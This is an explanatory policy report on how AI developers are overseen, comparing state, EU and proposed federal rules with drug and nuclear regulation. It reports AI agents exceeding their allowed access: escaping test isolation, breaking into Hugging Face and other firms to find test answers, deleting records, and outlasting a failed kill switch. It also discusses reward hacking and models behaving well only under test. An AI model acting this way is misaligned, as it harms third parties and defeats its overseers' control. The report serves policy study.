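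The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

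Neither the auditor nor the internal team is a gatekeeper under these terms. The company hires the auditor, and nothing in the published commitments lets the auditor delay a release. To resemble Naval Reactors, the internal team would need the power to overrule the managers responsible for launching products, and some protection from them, which Rickover's successors have by law.

The accord is a form of self-regulation. It improves on the chemical industry's original Responsible Care program because it provides for outside auditors. Reactor owners also set up INPO voluntarily, but the NRC and an insurer backed it. The AI companies' deadlines are public, so it will be easy to spot a company that hires no auditor, but not one that hires an undemanding auditor.

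### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is binding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes the duties it imposes. The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Stricter rules apply to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

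These larger companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including models that help with biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or evade human control. A company that fails to follow its framework, fails to report a serious incident, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

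Suppose a company has promised to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. If it releases such a model without them, California can seek a penalty. But the company could weaken the promise first, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The state enforces the standard that the company sets for itself, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking.

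The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for the companies involved. It is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. A company could commit several violations at once, and a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine. Still, fines alone are unlikely to deter a profitable release.

SB 53 may do more by giving the state information. Developers have 15 days to report critical incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The larger companies must also send summaries, normally every three months, to the state's emergency services office of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This gives officials some view of work that no customer has seen, but they can't halt it, and they mostly have to rely on what the companies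 tell them.

The law also bars companies from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing risks who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities. Larger developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An inspector can check practices like these, as Hopkins recommended.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

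How demanding these laws become will depend partly on the officials who apply them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

Massachusetts may go further and require independent evaluators to check the strongest models for catastrophic dangers, as Mendelsohn (2026) describes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The state senate passed the requirement in July as part of an economic development bill, but the house version doesn't include it. Negotiators have until January 5, 2027, to agree, or the bill lapses.

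### Europe can act after release

The EU AI Act applies stricter safety rules to general-purpose models offered in the EU and trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European AI Office can exempt a model. A Code of Practice explains how companies can comply, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

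The Code is more demanding than California's law. Signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators for each new model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release, about as long as the American government gets under Trump's order. Signatories must also guard against theft of their models by outsiders or insiders, and against a model copying itself out of the company. They must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Their reports must analyze the root cause.

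The Code also regulates safety culture, much as Norway did with its oil companies. Signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep risk managers independent, and give those managers incentives to estimate risks correctly.

These rules took effect in August 2025, and the EU AI Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Act lets the European Commission demand information, run its own evaluations of a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

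The Commission is therefore an inspector with an unusually strong power to remove a product, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. Withdrawing a model becomes harder to justify once people and businesses depend on it, just as the FDA finds it harder to act against a drug that doctors already prescribe.

European law also does little about models that never reach customers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Code's security measures can apply earlier in development, but a company could still use a powerful model for its own research for months without needing the Commission's consent.

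### Lawsuits and prosecutions

Courts can penalize carelessness, though they are not overseers in any of the four senses. Trump's order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies whose AI agents work with outside systems to check whether the agents might exceed their authorized access. It is unclear whether the main federal hacking law covers such cases, partly because the Supreme Court has read it narrowly.

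Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer crime law over a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. Anthropic has told investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

Liability is one factor other than internal culture that could make a company careful without a gatekeeper. It works best when the company knows what it could be liable for and can afford to pay for the harm. Neither is certain for AI. Courts have decades of judgments about harmful medicines but have barely begun to decide who is liable for an AI agent's actions. A large enough catastrophe could also cost more than any company is worth.

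### Bills that would create a gatekeeper

Three bills in Congress would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they leave to developers.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Who can block | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 | Independent verification organizations | The regulator, by withholding approval for release | The license concerns release |
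| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators working inside companies | The commerce secretary | Testing comes before internal as well as outside use |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, revised in November | Independent verification organizations | The commerce secretary, by emergency order in the July version | The July version's emergency orders could cover it |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to the FDA's model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, so a developer could not release its model without approval. Independent organizations would do the testing, and the quality of the government's decision would depend heavily on their work. The FAA similarly depended on Boeing's employees, although those employees worked for the company they were checking.

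The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also require models to meet federal safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

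It is also the only one of the three that directly addresses how fast AI improves. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. In practice, it could forbid fully automated AI research. The center would then regulate development itself, whereas the FDA leaves drug development alone until a company wants to test a drug on people.

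Hashim and colleagues call this the strongest bill. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Its effect on ordinary releases would depend on the final wording. If a developer could proceed unless the commerce secretary objected, the system would resemble American drug law before 1962, when one reviewer had to object repeatedly to keep thalidomide off the market.

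The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, under which the largest developers would have hired a federally licensed verification organization to assess them continuously. These were developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The organization would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If it concluded that catastrophe was imminent, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

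The secretary could then have suspended the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would have required a new finding. The secretary would have had to justify the order at a hearing. Each violation could have cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations would have been crimes.

These strong powers would have applied only when a catastrophe was imminent. The bill defined a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, release would have remained the company's decision, as the advocacy group ARI complained. The burden of proof was also the reverse of that in drug approval, where the company has to show that its product is safe.

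A law like this can also take powers away. The July version would have made its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. ARI warned that the ban on new state duties would start immediately, while the market for verification organizations would take years to develop. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

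Other proposals have circulated without becoming public bills. In September, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have required developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe and let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticized a leaked draft from Anthropic as weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

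None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. When the companies signed the accord in September, Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### The current checks compared

The table sets the checks on AI developers beside the overseers of the three older fields. It leaves out the pending bills.

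| Overseer or rule | Kind of overseer | When it can refuse | If the company or agency goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Gatekeeper | Before human trials and before sale | Seizure of the product, court orders or prosecution |
| Naval Reactors | Internal authority | From design through daily operation | Its field staff can stop the work |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Advisory overseer | Never | No penalty, though the energy secretary must answer its recommendations publicly |
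| Executive Order 14409 review | Advisory overseer, with unknown informal power | Never, in law | No legal penalty |
| Joint Commitment | None; self-regulation | Only if a company gives its own staff that power | Bad publicity |
| California's SB 53 | Inspector that relies on companies' reports | Never | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Inspector that relies on companies' reports | Never | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
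| EU AI Act | Inspector | After release, by restricting or withdrawing a model in the EU | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

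## How AI developers have behaved without a gatekeeper

AI developers halted some training and testing in 2026, held products back and published embarrassing findings about themselves, although no American regulator could make them do so. They also let their models break into other organizations' computers. Their conduct partly tests whether a company's own culture can keep dangerous research safe. The useful questions about each episode are who noticed the danger, who could have stopped the work and what made the company respond.

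### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, pursuing long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on isolating them from the internet, but the agents got around the isolation. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold solutions to their tests, and broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier moments when OpenAI could have acted.

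| Date | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software server, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the messages in early July |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
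| July 5 | The server had crashed, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it | It took the server offline, made fixes and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | It stopped the tests, and on July 20 it connected its agents to the break-in |

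Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem since May, but the information did not reach those who needed it. The on-call staff could apparently have stopped the test on June 27 but saw no reason to. Their decision looks worse now than it would have then, since OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. It is harder to excuse resuming the tests two days after finding that the server had a hostile administrator.

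OpenAI made the incident public on July 21. It could hardly have stayed silent for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's training may have unintentionally encouraged such behavior, because agents sometimes earned rewards after getting around a restriction. Careful staff can miss this kind of hazard even when they follow every procedure.

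### Who at OpenAI could say no

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* article republished by Business Standard. The *Times* saw the emails. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no extra security after their warning.

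OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers report. Pusateri also accepted that OpenAI needs to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article.

The two warnings reached the top of the company. If the newspaper's account is right, they failed because the people who received them were also trying to meet a release date. BP's safety experts were in a similar position before Deepwater Horizon.

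OpenAI's formal rules gave its safety staff no way to overrule those executives. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. The group therefore has roughly as much power as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and much less than Naval Reactors has.

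In early October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. The three said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had repeatedly broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid. If those colleagues believe the firings were retaliation, they may report fewer concerns, even if that belief is wrong.

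### What made OpenAI pause

After linking its agents to the break-in, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company cited the break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be able to hack at the level OpenAI defines as critical in its own rules.

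No law required the pause, and OpenAI says the security work brought great cost and delay. OpenAI used to monitor mainly the work it thought riskiest, but now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for its more capable models. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Under a new rule, if an alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On June 27, the test had continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, much as drug approval does.

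These precautions did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around a restricted training environment, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until October 1. It reacted much faster than in the summer, when about eight weeks passed between the first sighting of agents on the internet and the decision to stop the tests. Public pressure may have helped. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization.

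On September 28, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company wanted better protection against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay is the best evidence that OpenAI's culture can work, because staff objected and the company held back a product that it could legally have sold. However, the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the company stood to benefit from looking careful.

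The same day, OpenAI said that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, but calls this an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

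These measures resemble SUBSAFE's certification of submarines, but SUBSAFE's technical authority does not report to the managers responsible for the schedule. OpenAI does not need outside approval for its safety cases, so their value depends on whether somebody inside the company can reject one when a release is late.

### What Anthropic held back and what it missed

Anthropic restricted a model before any public accident forced it to. Claude Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking than earlier models that in April 2026 Anthropic limited it to selected organizations, which could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the improvement in exploiting flaws was real, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic therefore recognized a real danger and presumably gave up some sales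 because of it. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards.

Limiting who could use the model did not reduce the danger in Anthropic's own testing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic still did not know about it in April.

Anthropic found the incidents by going back through its records, a review it began after OpenAI's disclosure, according to McKerchar in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on July 30. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks.

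Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. One research model stopped when it realized its target was real, but when Anthropic reran parts of that attack, the model usually kept going.

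Anthropic's correction of its own explanation for the incidents counts in its favor. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that convenient explanation about six weeks later, in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Closer study had shown that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and that Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers edited the evidence to make this clearer. Merck, by contrast, spent years defending a convenient explanation of the heart attacks among Vioxx patients.

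Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was still arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. By September 1, Anthropic had also temporarily paused some training, according to Kahn (2026).

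### What outsiders found

Some of the most important discoveries came from outside the companies. Hugging Face detected the July break-in, and Anthropic found the January one because METR needed transcripts. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. In October, METR reported that outside testing had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

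METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to find out what is wrong with them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic then said in its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not believe AI had doubled the pace.

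In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The August report compared research with and without AI, not two periods, so this estimate alone does not contradict it. But METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase, and its separate review of the August report concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

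METR could not publish all its reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it is partly a safety argument. Still, readers cannot check the evidence, and the company under review decided what they would see. Redaction had been less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. METR said it had noted every redaction in that report that was important to its conclusions.

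A company can also limit what outsiders examine. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyze only the July 7 to 13 portion of the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune (2026). That week includes most of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not the sightings in May, the decision on June 27 to let the test continue or the company's response after July 19. The independent review therefore covered the models' behavior much better than the conduct of the people in charge of them.

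METR is in a weaker position than the three physicists who reviewed the nuclear stockpile for Congress in 1990, because METR needs the agreement of the company it is assessing. Its investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins, for example, began with an eight-week contract that both sides must agree to extend.

### Why candid companies look worse

A company that searches its records thoroughly finds more incidents than one that does not, so a company that has reported none may have had none or may not have looked. Suppose two companies have each had 10 break-ins. One searches all its records and publishes the 9 it finds, while the other searches a tenth of its records and publishes 1. The published figures make the more careful company look nine times as dangerous. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it searched more records, and the additional break-in was already seven months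 old. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI has had the most incidents of this kind, more than a dozen, according to the article that 杨 summarizes. It has also been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organizations affected, so its total may be high because its controls are weak, because it searched widely, or both. The victim discovered the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's openness about its own findings doesn't explain why that incident was counted. Incidents that victims or other outsiders discover are a fairer basis for comparing companies.

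Candor may also bring rewards. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the July disclosure was partly marketing, since a model that can break into three companies is obviously powerful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised Anthropic for voluntarily revealing alarming facts in August, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders cannot rule out such omissions when the company chooses what to publish.

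Rates are hardly easier to compare than totals. The first three incidents occurred in 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 break-in, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30 percent of the time. The rate in the original runs was probably low more because the models seldom met those conditions than because they behaved well in them.

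### A few months of evidence

OpenAI introduced most of its new safeguards between August and November 2026. If they achieved nothing and the company still had a serious escape every six months on average, there would be about a 72 percent chance of none in the two months after training resumed on October 1. Two months without a serious escape would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards work. The models also change too quickly for a long record to build up. The Navy has run reactors of related designs for decades, but Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5 with a newer version by the time it explained what Mythos 5 had done.

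The companies were also under heavy outside pressure in these months. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, other states asked it to preserve documents, and Congress and the White House were discussing new rules. The months before July are therefore a better guide than these pauses and disclosures to how the companies behave when they are under less scrutiny. In that period Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without an accident to prompt it, but it overlooked a break-in by one of its own models. OpenAI's executives, if the *Times* is right, put a release date ahead of two employees' warnings.

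## Which kind of oversight could work for AI developers

OpenAI's executives could set aside two employees' warnings because nobody else had a say. Other industries have given a say to licensing agencies, protected internal offices, inspectors from rival companies or on-site examiners. Each arrangement depended on conditions that AI companies only partly meet.

### Approving models as the FDA approves drugs

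In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI. The White House had rejected an "FDA for AI" that July. Carpenter and Ezell had examined FDA-style approval in 2024 and found it a poor fit for AI.

What an AI model can do may change after a regulator has approved it, whereas a drug stays the same molecule. A developer or a customer can retrain the model on new data or connect it to new software tools, and it is unclear how much change should count as a new product. Regulators can add up reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but they may learn little about the next version of a model from an incident with the current one. The company using a model may also not have built it, and may know too little about it to test it properly.

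Drug reviewers know most of the harms to look for and roughly how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of AI's known dangers, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Much AI safety testing is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also learn to behave well during tests.

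More tests would not necessarily help. Break-ins were very rare in Anthropic's original test runs, but when researchers recreated the conditions of one break-in, Mythos 5 usually acted harmfully. A regulator that had not thought of those conditions could have run the model thousands of times and then approved it.

AI risks can also spread. A drug's side effects mostly stay with the people who take it, but a thief can copy a model and use it anywhere, and a developer can move to a country with weaker rules. Common standards across countries would therefore matter far more for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell find some encouragement in the history of medicines. European regulators were once laxer than the FDA but moved toward its standards, though many people would have predicted the reverse.

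For now, enforcement may be easier than it looks, because there are few frontier developers and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that whoever supplies the computers could notice. Enforcement will get harder if new methods let small groups build dangerous models with less computing power.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval might someday work. American drug law started in 1906 with a power to inspect medicines and remove them after they had gone on sale. Stronger laws followed in 1938 and 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators could similarly learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting. Some of this has happened since 2024. California and the EU now both collect incident reports, and they identify the models they regulate mainly by the computing power used in training, which is crude but workable.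 But drug law took 56 years to get from inspection to something like its modern form. The worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, as Carpenter and Ezell concede, and regulators would then have no chance to correct their rules.

### Danger before release

A decision at release would come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A company could misuse such a model, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it.

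Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, whether for large training runs, major changes to a trained model, or the data centers that hold one. The nearest parallel in drug law is the FDA's 30-day review before human trials. Drug reviewers have animal results by then, but before a training run a regulator would have no model to test and could look only at how the company plans to contain and monitor the model, who can halt the run, and how earlier models behaved.

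These questions are about a facility and its staff, much like those a nuclear regulator asks before a reactor starts up. They are also easier to answer than whether a finished model is safe. An inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet without predicting what a model would do if it found one. Such a check might well have caught the configuration error that left Anthropic's models connected to the internet.

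### What delay would cost

Critics of approval say that the delay would do more harm than the review prevented. Like Peltzman's case against the 1962 drug law, their argument counts the people who lose when something useful arrives late. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would bring $100 billion in benefits a year and a review holds it back for 60 days. The delay costs about $16 billion. If the review might prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by at least 1.6 percentage points. It can't do that if the whole risk is 0.1 percent, but it might if the risk is 10 percent. People who agree on everything else can still disagree about the review, because nobody knows how to estimate that risk.

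The speed of AI development makes a thorough review harder. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within a few months, so an AI regulator would have to decide on a model within weeks. The studies of FDA deadlines are disputed, but they suggest that a regulator under that pressure would make more mistakes.

### A Rickover for an AI company

A company could set up its own version of Naval Reactors immediately. The office would need its own budget and engineers, and access to every project. Its head would need to be able to stop a training run or a release over the chief executive's objection, and be hard for executives to remove. The company would give up control of its own schedule, which could mean holding back a profitable model while a rival released one.

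The Navy has never had to keep its reactors safe under commercial pressure. No competitor can take its customers, and its reactor contractors gain nothing by finishing early. An AI company has to keep investors interested and often pays its staff partly in shares, so even its safety staff would gain from an early release. Naval Reactors could also insist on familiar technology, which a company selling the most capable model on the market can't do.

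Technology companies sometimes bind themselves to rules of their own. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how the engineers who keep large online services running set an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. A service that promises to work 99.9 percent of the time, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it is down for longer, new features have to wait. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is awkward and they have to account for it afterwards. The budget works because leaders have settled in advance whose objection will count, and don't reopen the argument before each launch. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts follows the same logic.

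Error budgets suit outages because a company loses its own customers when its service fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that the commitment to safety has to come from outside a firm when safety runs against the firm's interests in both the short and the long term. AI break-ins fall somewhere between these two cases. The Hugging Face incident brought OpenAI embarrassment and a lawsuit, but the systems the agents entered belonged to Hugging Face.

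A company's board can abolish a powerful safety office that it created, but only Congress can change the law that gives the directors of Naval Reactors their powers. A law for AI companies could require them to have a powerful safety office and forbid executives to dismiss its head without a regulator's consent. The regulator would need much less expertise to tell whether a dismissal was a reprisal than to judge a model.

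### Inspection by rivals

AI developers share one of the conditions that made INPO work for reactor owners: they are few, and an accident at one can cause trouble for all of them. Anthropic seems to have recognized this when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. But reactor owners mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from another company could watch a control room without learning how to win the owner's customers. A visitor from a rival AI developer would see the methods that give the company its lead. Anthropic has already kept some of METR's evidence from the public because it might help other developers. Competitors that agreed to hold back products could also face antitrust problems.

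*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a looser kind of peer pressure, which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

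This is plausible, since leading AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employer, but the account comes from someone whose company benefits from being thought responsible. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also thinks the "top" that Anthropic has reached is badly inadequate. Recruits can reward only what they can see from outside, and they would not have seen OpenAI's on-call staff decide to let a test continue on June 27.

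It is unclear how rivals would respond to a developer that refused inspection or ignored its results. They could criticize it in public or expel it from an association, but the chemical industry's record suggests that expulsions would be rare. INPO's private ratings mattered partly because the NRC could close a plant. Amodei does not expect voluntary pressure to be enough either. He writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen). On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that their plan does not say who would enforce these limits.

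### Auditors, and who pays them

Professional auditors could see a company's secrets without being its competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, sets out a detailed plan for such audits. They would cover the whole company, including the models it sells, its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety.

The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, in the near term, for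 the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. They might examine a model's internal workings, its training records and how the company divides computing power between projects, and they might interview staff. To protect secrets, some auditors might read certain documents only on company premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. Findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, because a change to a model can make an audit out of date within days.

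An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. It treats other ways of paying auditors as an urgent question. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", like the board that Congress created to oversee financial auditors in 2002 after Enron and other accounting scandals. Several co-authors work for organizations that already assess AI companies and might expand under such a system, though that does not make their concerns about payment less sensible.

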